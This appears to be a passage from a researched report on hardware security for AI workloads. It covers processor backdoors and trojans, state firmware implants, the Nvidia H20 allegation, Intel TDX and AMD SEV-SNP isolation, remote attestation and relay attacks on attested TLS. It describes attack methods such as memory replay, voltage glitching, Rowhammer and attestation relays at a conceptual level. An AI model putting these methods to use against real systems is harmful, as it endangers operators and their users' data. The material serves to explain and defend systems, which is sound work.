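| VMScape, Zen 4 | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 139 years | Kaspersky |
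| TONTOU, Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | 6 seconds | 811 years | Trujillo and Yan |
| Branch Target Reuse, Intel | 5.7 KB per second | Under 0.01 seconds | About 9 months | TechRadar |

The times exclude the search for the right address, which can take much longer than the reading. Trujillo and Yan needed 18 minutes to find the file of password hashes, and succeeded in only five of ten attempts. It is still quite practical to steal a key or a short prompt this way, but not to copy a large model. All these attacks require the attacker's code to run on the victim's machine, so renting a whole server removes the risk of attack by other tenants.

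### The VIA C3 and other undocumented features

Nothing suggests anyone planted these flaws. The security researcher Christopher Domas presented a better candidate for a deliberate processor backdoor at the Black Hat conference in August 2018. It was in the VIA C3, a low-power x86 processor from the early 2000s used mainly in thin clients and embedded equipment.

Domas found clues in patents to a second instruction set inside the chip. Once one bit in a control register was set, a program could access this instruction set by running a special launch instruction. Normally only the kernel can set that bit, but Domas found that some chips came with it already set. The hidden instructions ignored the privilege rings, so an ordinary program in ring 3 could use them to alter kernel memory and give itself administrator privileges. Domas worked out part of the instruction set by automated testing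 on a small group of thin clients.

Domas called this a hardware backdoor. Critics pointed out that VIA's own datasheet mentions an "alternate instruction set", gives the control bit and the launch instruction, and warns that the instructions can bypass privilege checks. According to the datasheet, the feature was for testing, debugging and special applications, and customers who needed the details should contact VIA. VIA certainly added the access deliberately, but it hid only the instructions. The evidence fits a debugging feature that someone carelessly left on. There is no sign that anyone meant to use it against owners, but those who never read the datasheet were as exposed as they would have been to a malicious backdoor.

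Intel processors also have undocumented instructions. In 2021 Ermolov, Goryachy and their colleague Dmitry Sklyarov found two that can read and write a core's internal structures, including those that control microcode. They work only when the chip is in a debugging mode that Intel normally locks, so they are much less dangerous than the C3's unlocked control bit.

### State implants in firmware

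There is strong public evidence that states tamper with firmware, beyond the NSA's implants for server BIOSes. In 2015 Kaspersky described malware from the Equation Group, which many researchers link to the NSA, that could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from about a dozen brands. The malware survived reformatting and could create a hidden storage area. An NSA document published in 2014 describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the packages on. CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 include implants for the boot firmware of Apple computers. Other countries do this too. Besides the Russian LoJax, researchers have found MoonBounce, a boot implant they attribute to a Chinese-speaking group.

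In most of these cases, the attacker changed a product after its manufacturer had finished it. The Juniper case is closer to a true backdoor. In December 2015, the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in the firmware of its own firewalls. One change added a hidden master password, disguised as ordinary debugging code, and another let anyone who held a certain secret decrypt private network traffic. Somebody added both deliberately and concealed them, but it is not publicly established who did so.

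Manufacturers have also cooperated with intelligence agencies. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had weakened products it sold to other governments.

The evidence for tampering with hardware in commercial servers is far weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Nobody has publicly proved that any widely sold CPU or AI accelerator has a trojan in its silicon, either. States may prefer firmware backdoors because they can aim them at chosen victims and remove them later, while a trojan in a mass-produced chip would also reach their own side's computers.

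### The H20 allegation and chip location bills

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI accelerator it had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they have no kill switches either, and argued that any such control would help hackers.

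Both sides had reasons for their positions. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and the US government had just agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales there. Nvidia stood to lose a large market if customers believed the charge. The allegation is unproven, and no one has published a captured command that shut down an H20 or firmware containing such a function, either of which would be real evidence.

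The regulator had a reason to raise location tracking, because American legislators were openly proposing it to stop smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version, sponsored by Tom Cotton, would require location verification on advanced chips for export within 180 days and require licence holders to report diverted chips (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would study further protections (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*).

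Location verification need not involve new hardware. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute text, would accept on-site audits, certification by a US company that controls the chips, or a "ping" from a trusted server. A ping test measures how long the chip takes to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

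A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The test still depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who copied the key could have another device near the server answer instead.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. According to *Tech* (2026), a report posted by Senator Banks's office in July, a major amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include it, along with two other bills on chip exports. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists passage in both chambers and the president's signature as pending, so location verification appears not to be law yet.

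A location check required by a public law would not be a backdoor, because the buyer would know about it. More ambitious controls are a long way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of 20 proposed mechanisms. This ranking casts some doubt on the Chinese regulator's use of the word "mature", although a crude hidden off switch would be much easier to build than the tamper-resistant systems Ansari assesses.

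### Why tests and source review cannot rule out a trojan

Nvidia could not have disproved the allegation by handing over an H20 for testing. A hardware trojan can stay inactive until it detects a trigger that only its maker knows. Suppose that the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. A laboratory that tried a billion numbers per second would need

2^64 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 585 years,

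to try them all. A trigger of two such numbers in succession would put the search out of reach for ever.

Researchers at the University of Michigan showed in 2016 how small a trojan can be. Their A2 design uses a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a neighbouring wire switches. If a program makes the wire switch rapidly enough, the capacitor fills and changes the bit that holds the processor's privilege level. In normal use the charge leaks away. The team built A2 into a real chip based on an open-source processor. It gave an ordinary program full privileges when triggered and stayed inactive while standard benchmark programs ran. An attacker could add it at the factory, after the designers had finished their checks. A2 is a laboratory demonstration, and nobody has found anything like it in a commercial product.

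Reviewing a chip's source would not reveal A2, because the trojan is not in it. Engineers write the chip's design in a programming language, software converts it into a layout of transistors and wires, and a factory makes masks and silicon from the layout. A reviewer of the source has to trust every later step. In 2013 another group, including Georg Becker and Christof Paar, described a trojan that leaves even the layout of the wires unchanged by altering only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. They showed how this could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design while it still passed its built-in self-test.

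Comparing electron microscope images of the finished chip with its layout works better. In 2023 researchers in Germany and Belgium used this method on four chips containing 40 deliberate changes in total and found 37. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. Current AI accelerators have much finer features and far more transistors. Ansari cites a proposed control circuit of under 40,000 transistors, which on an Nvidia H100 would be about one transistor in every two million. The comparison also requires the designer's confidential layout, and it would not expose a trojan that the designer had included in it. Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so a buyer can examine only samples, not the chip that will run the workload.

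## How confidential virtual machines keep host firmware out of memory

No buyer can rule out hidden functions in a processor, so its users have to trust the maker. Confidential virtual machines are designed so that users do not also have to trust the hypervisor, the firmware or the machine's administrators.

### How TDX protects a guest

Intel introduced TDX on some of its 4th generation Xeon Scalable processors. TDX lets a hypervisor manage its guests without being able to read their private memory. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but an Intel-signed program called the TDX module handles any operation that involves a guest's private data. Google's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the module as essentially a second hypervisor between the guest and the host's hypervisor.

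The TDX module runs in Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), a CPU mode created for it, and occupies a reserved range of main memory. According to an Intel white paper, the processor aborts any attempt to access that range by other software, including code running in System Management Mode (SMM), or by a device using DMA. The module cannot read SMM's memory either.

Setting up a protected guest involves several steps:

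1. While the machine boots, the boot firmware reserves memory for SEAM and runs MCHECK, an Intel program that checks the machine's settings.
2. The host starts a small Intel-signed loader, which runs entirely in the processor's cache while the other cores are idle. It installs a second loader in the reserved memory.
3. The second loader checks Intel's signature on the TDX module, measures the module and installs it.
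4. To create a guest, the hypervisor chooses some memory pages and an unused key number. The TDX module has the processor generate a random encryption key for that number and assigns the key to the guest.
5. The module copies the guest's first software into the chosen pages and measures it. If the hypervisor adds pages later, the guest has to accept them before it can use them.
6. Whenever the guest stops running, the module saves the contents of the processor's registers in encrypted memory and clears them before the hypervisor takes over.

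The key number, or KeyID, occupies the top bits of each physical address. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 6 bits for KeyIDs, 4 of them reserved for TDX. The 6 bits allow 64 KeyIDs. Numbers 0 to 3 are "shared", so ordinary software can use them, and numbers 4 to 63 are "private". If software outside SEAM uses an address with a private KeyID, the processor raises a page fault. The keys stay inside the processor's memory encryption engines. Data in the caches is unencrypted, and the engines encrypt each 64-byte cache line when the processor writes it to memory.

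TDX also takes the page tables for private memory away from the hypervisor. Each guest has two sets of second-level tables. The hypervisor writes the set for shared memory, which the guest uses to exchange data with disks and networks. The TDX module writes the set for private memory and encrypts those tables with the guest's key. It also records the owner of each physical page, so the hypervisor can't give the same private page to two guests or place it at two addresses in one guest. These records and related data take up about 1/256 of the server's memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

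### MCHECK and the boot firmware

The boot firmware configures the memory controller and many processor registers before the TDX module loads. TDX treats this firmware as potentially hostile, so something else has to check that configuration.

An attacker who controls the firmware could, for example, map two physical addresses to the same location in the memory chips. The processor would guard the TDX module's memory at one address while the host read it through the other. MCHECK looks for such duplicate mappings. It also checks that memory encryption, error correction and protection against DMA are on, and that sensitive registers have consistent values.

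Intel delivers MCHECK inside the CPU's microcode update, which Intel signs and encrypts. Aktas and colleagues worked closely with Intel but did not get to see MCHECK's source code. Their main concern about MCHECK was its reliance on secrecy, and they urged Intel to publish the code. They also identified a possible attack in which the firmware orders a drop in the processor's voltage just before MCHECK starts, so that the drop disrupts the check midway. They had no suitable hardware to test this.

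Three years later, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, still described MCHECK as undocumented and closed source. This secrecy adds little to Intel's power over its customers, because Intel also makes the processor and signs the module, but it makes honest mistakes in MCHECK harder for outsiders to find. By contrast, Intel has published the TDX module's code, and in the same assessment Google's team found five vulnerabilities in the module, which Intel has since fixed.

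### An attempt to read the model's weights

Suppose that a page of model weights is in a server's main memory, and a compromised network card tries to read it by DMA.

In an ordinary virtual machine, the card receives the weights unencrypted if the hypervisor's IOMMU tables allow the access, and a hostile hypervisor can allow it. The Management Engine (ME) can read them too, unless the host has configured VT-d to exclude it.

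The card could send a request with a TDX guest's private KeyID, but Aktas and colleagues report that the IOMMU drops device requests for private memory no matter how the host has programmed it. The protection therefore no longer depends on the hypervisor's tables.

The card could instead request the same location with a shared KeyID, and a hostile hypervisor could let that request through the IOMMU. However, the memory controller keeps an ownership bit for each cache line, which it sets to 1 when something writes the line with a private KeyID. If the card uses a shared KeyID to read such a line, the controller returns a fixed pattern (all zeros, according to Cheng and colleagues), so the card cannot read the weights even in encrypted form.

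The card may still be able to overwrite the page. Writing with a shared KeyID clears the line's ownership bit. When the guest next reads that line, the processor reports an error and the TDX module shuts the guest down. An attacker could destroy the copy of the weights in memory this way, but could not read it or secretly substitute different weights.

No public source appears to confirm that TDX blocks the ME specifically. Intel's white paper comes closest. It lists "other platform firmware" and all devices, "discrete and integrated", among the things a guest does not trust. Intel has also said that VT-d can block a compromised ME's DMA, which implies that the ME's requests pass through the IOMMU. If so, the IOMMU should drop the ME's requests for private memory like those of any other device. The ownership bit is a second barrier because the memory controller checks it on every read.

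This is a strong argument from the design, but nobody seems to have published a test with hostile ME firmware on a TDX server. The ME's indirect route, defeating Boot Guard to start malicious boot firmware, should also be much less useful against TDX. However, TDX would then rely more on MCHECK to catch whatever that firmware changes.

The same barriers keep out devices that the guest wants to use. A guest has to receive its weights through shared memory, which the host can read, so the owner must encrypt them before sending and the guest must decrypt them in private memory. To pass them to a graphics processor, the guest must encrypt them again and copy them back to shared memory. Intel (2024) presented TDX Connect as a way for a guest to give trusted devices direct access to its private memory. Intel lists TDX Connect as part of TDX 2.0, with an architecture specification updated in June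 2025.

### How SEV-SNP protects a guest

On AMD machines, a separate processor called the AMD Secure Processor, or PSP, does much of the work that the TDX module does on Intel machines. Communications of the ACM's *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes it as a microcontroller on the same chip as the main cores, with its own memory, fuses and cryptographic hardware. It runs firmware that AMD signs, and it creates and destroys protected guests, manages their keys, helps move them between servers and signs reports on what the machine has loaded.

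Like the ME, the PSP is a separate processor with its own signed firmware. TDX is meant to be safe even if the ME is hostile, but SEV-SNP depends on a trustworthy PSP, so a flaw in the PSP, like the one Shen and Qin exploited on Milan, can undermine the security of every guest on the machine.

Each guest gets a random encryption key when it starts. The memory controllers encrypt with AES-128, or with AES-256 on fourth-generation EPYC and later. A bit in the guest's page tables marks each page as private or shared.

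Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from overwriting a page or replacing it with an old copy. AMD designed its first two generations of SEV for a hypervisor that might have flaws but meant no harm. SEV-SNP, the third generation, assumes that the hypervisor is malicious, according to a white paper by AMD (2020). It adds the reverse map table, which records the owner of each 4 KB page in a 16-byte entry. The table's size is

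16 ÷ 4,096 = 1/256 of the memory it covers,

or 4 GB on a server with 1 TB.

The reverse map table is indexed by physical address, whereas a page table is used to find one. For each page, it lists the owner and, if the owner is a guest, the address where that guest should see the page. The cores and the IOMMU normally check this table after translating an address. If the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page, the processor raises a page fault. If the hypervisor maps the page to the wrong address in the guest, the mapping doesn't match the table entry and the guest's access fails.

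The hypervisor could also try to assign two physical pages to one guest address and switch between them, so that the guest sometimes reads out-of-date data. To prevent this, each entry has a "validated" bit. The hardware clears it when the hypervisor assigns a page, and only the guest can set it. A guest that validates each address only once will get an exception if the hypervisor swaps in another page.

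*RMPocalypse* (2025), a paper presented at a security conference, describes an attack on the reverse map table and reports that it works on every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5.

If a hostile hypervisor reads a page of model weights in a SEV-SNP guest, it gets ciphertext. The processor checks all writes against the reverse map table but doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, because AMD reasoned that encryption already protects the data. A network card can't read the plaintext by DMA either, and the table blocks it from writing to the page. Unlike SEV-SNP, TDX hides even the ciphertext from host software.

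These checks slow third-generation EPYC processors by about 4% on a standard set of integer calculations and 2% on a Java server test, according to Communications of the ACM. AMD has also announced SEV-TIO, its counterpart to TDX Connect.

### What each design trusts

Aktas and colleagues list four parts in TDX's trusted computing base (TCB):

- the TDX module, including the loader that installs it
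- Intel's authenticated code modules, which are signed programs that run in a privileged CPU state
- the quoting enclave, which signs reports for distant customers
- the CPU hardware

The BIOS, SMM, the host's operating system and the hypervisor are all outside it.

This short list covers a lot of code. The authenticated code modules all have the same privileges, including access to SEAM's memory, so a flaw in one unrelated to TDX could still compromise every TDX guest. The CPU also depends on microcode, including MCHECK. Intel added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module between versions 1.0 and 1.5 to support features such as moving a running guest to another server.

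AMD trusts its own chip, the PSP and its firmware, and the guest. It treats all other CPU software and every PCI device as hostile. Customers of either company also have to trust the software inside their own guest. If the program that serves the model has a flaw that leaks prompts, encrypting memory won't stop the leak.

The following table shows what each attacker could get from a guest's private memory if the designs worked as intended.

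| Attacker | Ordinary virtual machine | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management Engine | The data, unless VT-d blocks it | Nothing, by inference from the design | Not present on AMD machines |
| SMM code | The data | Nothing | At most ciphertext |
| UEFI firmware | The data | Nothing, if MCHECK catches unsafe settings | At most ciphertext |
| BMC | The data, directly on some boards or through altered boot firmware | Nothing by direct reads | At most ciphertext by direct reads |
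| PCIe device | Whatever the IOMMU allows | Nothing | At most ciphertext |
| Malicious microcode | The data | The data | The data |
| AMD's security processor (PSP) | Probably the data, on AMD machines | Not present on Intel machines | The data, because it manages the keys |
| Someone on the memory bus | The data, unless the owner has turned on memory encryption | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

An attacker might also use the baseboard management controller (BMC) against TDX. Aktas and colleagues point out that some BMCs can control the server's power supply, which an attacker could try to disturb at the right moment to make the CPU skip an instruction in MCHECK or a loader. The reviewers did not investigate this further.

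Neither design fully hides how a guest uses its memory. A hypervisor can work out which pages a TDX guest uses by temporarily blocking some of them and watching for errors. AMD's threat model excludes attempts to identify a guest's program from its memory accesses, because AMD considers the data more sensitive than the program's identity.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

TDX encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a method originally developed for disks. It processes data in 16-byte blocks according to the formula

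C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where P is the original block, C is the ciphertext and E is AES encryption with the guest's key. T, called the tweak, depends on the block's address. Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper that the processor calculates it by encrypting the physical address with a separate key.

Suppose that a guest writes the same block P at two addresses, with tweaks T₁ and T₂. The ciphertexts are

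C₁ = E(P ⊕ T₁) ⊕ T₁ and C₂ = E(P ⊕ T₂) ⊕ T₂.

Because T₁ and T₂ differ, C₁ and C₂ will almost certainly differ, which stops an observer from spotting the same data at different addresses. But if the guest writes P twice at the same address, then T₁ = T₂ and C₁ = C₂, because nothing in the formula changes with time.

An observer can therefore tell when a block changes and when it returns to an earlier value. This reveals almost nothing about a model's weights, which stay the same while the model answers questions. The leak is more dangerous for a block that can hold only a few values, such as a flag that a program sets according to one bit of a secret key. Someone who learns which ciphertext goes with which value can read the flag without breaking the encryption.

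AMD's memory encryption also depends on the address and has the same weakness. A hostile hypervisor can watch the ciphertext directly on AMD machines, but on TDX the observer has to tap the memory bus.

### Integrity modes and the missing freshness guarantee

Encryption hides data but does not reveal tampering, so TDX has two integrity modes. Logical integrity relies on the ownership bit alone. Cryptographic integrity adds a message authentication code (MAC), a 28-bit check value that the processor calculates from the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit with a secret key. If someone alters a line at random, the old MAC will match the new contents with a probability of only

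1 ÷ 2^28, or about 1 in 268 million.

A failed check shuts the guest down, so an attacker can't simply keep trying against the same guest.

| Event | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Host software or a device overwrites a private line | Detected when the guest reads it | Detected when the guest reads it |
| Bits in a private line flip | Missed, unless error correction catches them | Detected |
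| Someone on the memory bus changes the ciphertext | Missed, unless error correction catches it | Detected |
| Someone on the memory bus restores an old line with its old check data | Missed | Missed |

An attacker can use Rowhammer to flip bits in a memory chip by reading neighbouring rows very often. A flip in encrypted data makes the whole 16-byte block decrypt to random values. A flip in the ownership bit could be worse, because it could let the host read the ciphertext or put back an old copy. Aktas and colleagues found that an early version of TDX let a privileged attacker turn off error correction, which made bit flips easier to cause. Intel fixed the problem before releasing the processors.

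Cryptographic integrity is the stronger mode, but it leaves less space for correcting ordinary faults because the processor stores the MACs in the part of memory meant for error correction. Aktas and colleagues say that Intel added logical integrity later so that TDX would work with more kinds of memory.

Neither mode prevents someone with physical access from replaying old memory contents. An old line, its MAC and its ownership bit, all written by the processor, remain valid at that address as long as the guest's key is the same. Intel acknowledges in its white paper that TDX does not defend against such replays. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine from SEV-SNP's threat model, calling them very complex and resource-intensive.

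Intel's white paper doesn't give a reason for this gap, but the cost of closing it is a likely one. To recognise old data, the processor needs a version counter for every line, and it must protect the counters from replay too. The usual solution is a tree. Each line of counters protects several lines below it, and the processor keeps the top of the tree on the chip, where nobody can replace it. If each counter line covers eight lines, 128 MB of memory needs

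2^27 ÷ 2^6 = 2^21 = 8^7 lines, and so 7 levels.

A terabyte contains 2^34 lines and needs 12 levels. A memory read could then require up to 12 further reads to check the counters, although caching would avoid many of them. The counters would take up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ... = 1/7 of the memory they protect,

or about 146 GB per terabyte.

Intel's early SGX enclaves used a tree of this kind, usually with only 128 MB of protected memory. A model with 140 GB of weights would have been about a thousand times too big. Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to its 3rd generation Xeon Scalable servers, and raised the limit to up to 512 GB per processor. TDX and SEV-SNP also omit the tree, which makes room for large AI models but leaves the memory bus as a weak point.

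### Why neither company promises availability

A confidential virtual machine still depends on its host for processor time, memory and network access. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao therefore exclude denial of service by the host from their threat model, as Intel and AMD do from theirs.

The hardware doesn't guarantee that a guest will keep running, and this is partly deliberate. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always interrupt or terminate a guest, so that a malicious customer can't refuse to give back a server. A cloud company also needs that power to carry out repairs and deal with unpaid bills. No hardware feature could keep a guest running in any case, since the operator can always unplug the machine.

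A hostile host can therefore stop an AI service or end a training run at any time, even if it never reads the model's weights. Customers who can't accept that risk need to save encrypted copies of their work with another provider.

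## What remote attestation proves and what it leaves open

A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine cannot see whether the server has encrypted the machine's memory or what software is running. The operator could supply an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was confidential. Remote attestation lets the customer check a report signed by the hardware before sending anything secret. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI treats remote attestation and the trusted execution environment (TEE) as the two key elements of confidential computing.

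### Measurements and the extension rule

A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, 48 bytes long in TDX and SEV-SNP. Changing a single bit of a kernel completely changes its measurement.

A computer loads many pieces of software in turn, and a TPM has room for only a few hashes. It therefore combines them in registers that software can't write to directly. Software can only "extend" a register, according to the rule

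new = H(old || H(code)),

where H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. Suppose that a register starts at 0 and the machine loads boot loader A, then kernel B. The register goes through two values:

R₁ = H(0 || H(A)) and R₂ = H(R₁ || H(B)).

Loading B before A would give H(H(0 || H(B)) || H(A)), a different result, so the final value depends on the order as well as the contents.

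Suppose the machine loads malware X instead of A. The firmware measures X before running it, so the register already contains H(0 || H(X)) when X takes control. X can extend the register repeatedly, but to hide itself it would need an input that brings the register to R₂, and finding one would mean breaking the hash function. Only a restart resets the register, and then the recording begins again.

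The machine also keeps a log of what it loaded. A verifier can recalculate the register from the log, and any altered or missing entry will produce the wrong value. All of this depends on an unaltered first stage, because an altered one could record the hashes of clean software while loading something else.

### TPM reports and confidential virtual machine reports

TPM measured boot covers the host. The register PCR 0 reflects the boot firmware, microcode patches and early boot settings, and PCR 4 reflects the boot loader, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*. A confidential virtual machine's report covers the guest's initial software and the components that protect the guest. It leaves out the host's boot firmware and hypervisor because the guest should not have to trust them.

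| | TPM measured boot | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software measured | Host's firmware, boot loader and kernel | Guest's initial contents, plus the TDX module | Guest's initial contents |
| Recording later steps | Firmware and operating system extend the registers | Guest can extend four registers | Needs an addition such as a virtual TPM |
| What signs the report | The TPM | Intel's quoting enclave | AMD's security processor (PSP) |
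| Space for the guest's or client's own data | A field for a random challenge | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |

The 64-byte field matters because it can tie a report to a particular conversation. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that, on AMD machines, the guest supplies the field's contents and the firmware signs them without interpreting them. The report therefore proves only that this guest asked for those bytes to appear in it.

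### One exchange, from challenge to key

Suppose that a hospital wants to send patient notes to an AI service on a rented server.

1. The hospital's software picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the service. An attacker can't answer with an old report, because no old report contains this number.
2. The guest creates a pair of keys in its private memory. It puts a hash of the challenge and its public key into the 64-byte field and requests a report.
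3. The hardware adds the guest's measurements, the security version numbers (SVNs) of its own components and settings such as whether debugging is on. It then signs the report.
4. The hospital's software checks the signature with the public key in the chip's certificate. A second certificate vouches for the first, and so on up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the hospital already has. The software also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.
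5. The software recalculates the hash in the 64-byte field. It compares the measurements with a list of expected ones, and rejects the report if debugging is on, since that would let the host read the guest's memory.
6. It compares the SVNs with the hospital's policy, which sets the oldest versions it will accept.
7. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the notes so that only the holder of the guest's private key can read them.

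The model's owner performs the same checks before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The owner wants a program that won't export the weights, while the hospital wants one that won't store its prompts. If the service uses a graphics processor, that device issues its own report, which somebody also has to check.

Attestation adds a noticeable but tolerable delay. Sardar (2026) quotes Markus Rudy's measurements of Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs software containers in confidential virtual machines, in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*. Connecting and receiving a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD and 1,020 on Intel. Checking the Intel report took another 340 milliseconds, mostly for requests to other servers. Rudy suspected that AMD was faster because its report omits the chip's certificate, which the client then has to fetch.

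### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report identifies the loaded code but does not show that the code is free of flaws. A flawed program's measurement will match the expected value on every machine that runs it, so somebody still has to read the code or trust a person who has.

The report also describes only the moment of signing. An attacker who breaks into the guest an hour later through its network service leaves the launch measurement unchanged. Repeating the attestation would catch an attacker who loads a program that the guest measures, but not necessarily one who takes over a program already running. The launch measurement often doesn't cover the weights either, because the guest loads them after it starts. Sardar lists weights and the working context of AI agents among the facts not yet available while a connection is being set up. A guest on TDX can add a hash of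 the weights to one of its registers if its software is written to do so.

Intel and AMD certify that a chip is genuine, but not where it is or who owns it. A valid report could come from a guarded data centre or from a server in somebody's garage, where the owner can attach equipment to the memory bus. An AMD report can identify the chip, but that helps only a client who has a list of the cloud company's chips. Participants in the standards debate have asked how clients would get one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an additional proof of which organisation holds the machine, so that a client could accept only machines held by an organisation it trusts to prevent physical attacks.

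Remote attestation depends on the manufacturer's honesty and the secrecy of its keys. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and reports signed with that key would look genuine. An attacker with a leaked key could also forge reports, as Shen and Qin showed when they extracted the seed from AMD's Milan processor. Other attacks have led to forged reports too.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that Intel and AMD use to sign attestation reports. A manufacturer can distribute firmware that signs reports with a newer method, but it cannot change the chip's ROM or fuses, which determine what firmware the chip accepts and which secrets its keys come from. Anyone who could forge the manufacturer's older firmware signatures could load their own firmware at a lower level than the new signing code and misuse those secrets, so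 replacing the processor might be the only complete fix.

#### Who publishes the expected measurements

A client needs reference values to compare a report with, and for TPMs these are hard to establish. Unmitigated Risk explains that updating any component gives the affected register a completely different value. If a fleet of servers has three firmware versions and four microcode versions, PCR 0 alone can have 3 × 4 = 12 legitimate values, even if every server uses the same settings.

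A confidential virtual machine has fewer components to account for, but somebody still has to publish the right hashes. If the service's operator publishes a hash without the source code, the client learns only that the operator is running the program the operator chose. Ideally the operator also publishes the source and a build process that produces the same file each time, so outsiders can calculate the hash themselves.

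The checking software can also fail. In August 2026, Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, disclosed that its software could accept a SEV-SNP report whose 64-byte field was empty or missing. The same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, whose automatically generated policies did not detect every substituted container image. *TrustMee* (2026) tries to make checking easier by having the TEE supply the code that verifies its own report. The client then needs a separate reason to trust that code, because a dishonest machine could supply a verifier that approves every report.

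### TCB recovery and SGX.Fail

When researchers find a flaw in a trusted component, the manufacturer has to repair the machines and stop clients from trusting unrepaired ones. This process is called TCB recovery.

The manufacturer distributes new microcode or firmware with a higher security version number (SVN). On AMD machines, the repaired chip also gets a new signing key, which AMD certifies for the new version. The manufacturer then updates its public list of acceptable versions. Clients who follow the list will reject a machine that reports the old SVN.

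It is difficult for the manufacturer to decide when to mark an old version as unsafe, because server owners often have to wait for a BIOS update and then restart every machine. Marking it immediately stops services whose operators have done nothing wrong, while waiting lets vulnerable machines continue to pass. Intel's system also has intermediate verdicts, such as one for a machine that is safe only if the software in the enclave includes certain protections. The client has to decide whether to accept such a machine.

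*SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) examined Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them in Intel's SGX enclaves. Every participating machine had to pass attestation before its enclave received a copy of the network's master key.

In August 2022, another team disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that let someone who controlled a machine read data from its enclaves. Vulnerable machines could still pass attestation after the disclosure. The *SGX.Fail* team joined the network with one of them and extracted the master key, which could have decrypted every private transaction since the network began. Repairing the machines later could not make those transactions secret again, because anybody could already have copied the encrypted records from the public blockchain.

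The team also extracted keys from PowerDVD, a film player that used SGX to protect Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Its publisher had to choose between accepting vulnerable PCs and refusing to play films for paying customers whose computers had no update. An AI company that gives the same decryption key to thousands of servers faces a similar problem, since an attacker needs to break only one machine that its policy still accepts.

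### A valid report from the wrong machine

In the exchange above, the hospital encrypted its notes with a key named in the report. Most services would rather use TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. When a TLS 1.3 connection begins, the client and server exchange fresh public values and use them to calculate a shared secret, from which they derive the encryption keys. The server also signs this handshake with a long-term key to show who it is. Combining TLS with attestation is called attested TLS, and in 2026 researchers published two kinds of attack on it.

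The first is diversion, in which a network attacker redirects a client to a different machine running the same software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard, that send an attestation report in place of the server's usual certificate. The client can then verify that it has reached the right software on genuine hardware, but not the right server. Diversion is dangerous if the attacker has broken the other machine's protection.

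The second is a relay, which uses a genuine machine only as a source of reports:

1. The client connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the service, and sends its challenge.
2. The attacker forwards the challenge to a genuine confidential virtual machine and receives a valid report.
3. The attacker passes the report to the client. The signature, measurements and SVNs are all correct.
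4. The client encrypts its prompts with keys that it shares with the attacker.

The attacker can read the prompts and forward them to the real service, so the client gets normal answers. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this endpoint-substitution relay.

#### Seven bindings

The defence is to tie the report to the connection through data in the 64-byte field. Sardar and colleagues tested seven such "bindings" for protocols that produce the report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found a relay attack on all seven.

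| What the report contains | Known users | What a relay attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's earlier design | To forward the number |
| Client's separate attestation challenge | None listed | To forward the challenge |
| "Early exporter", a value derived from the client's first message | None listed | To forward the value |
| Server's public key | None listed | The matching private key |
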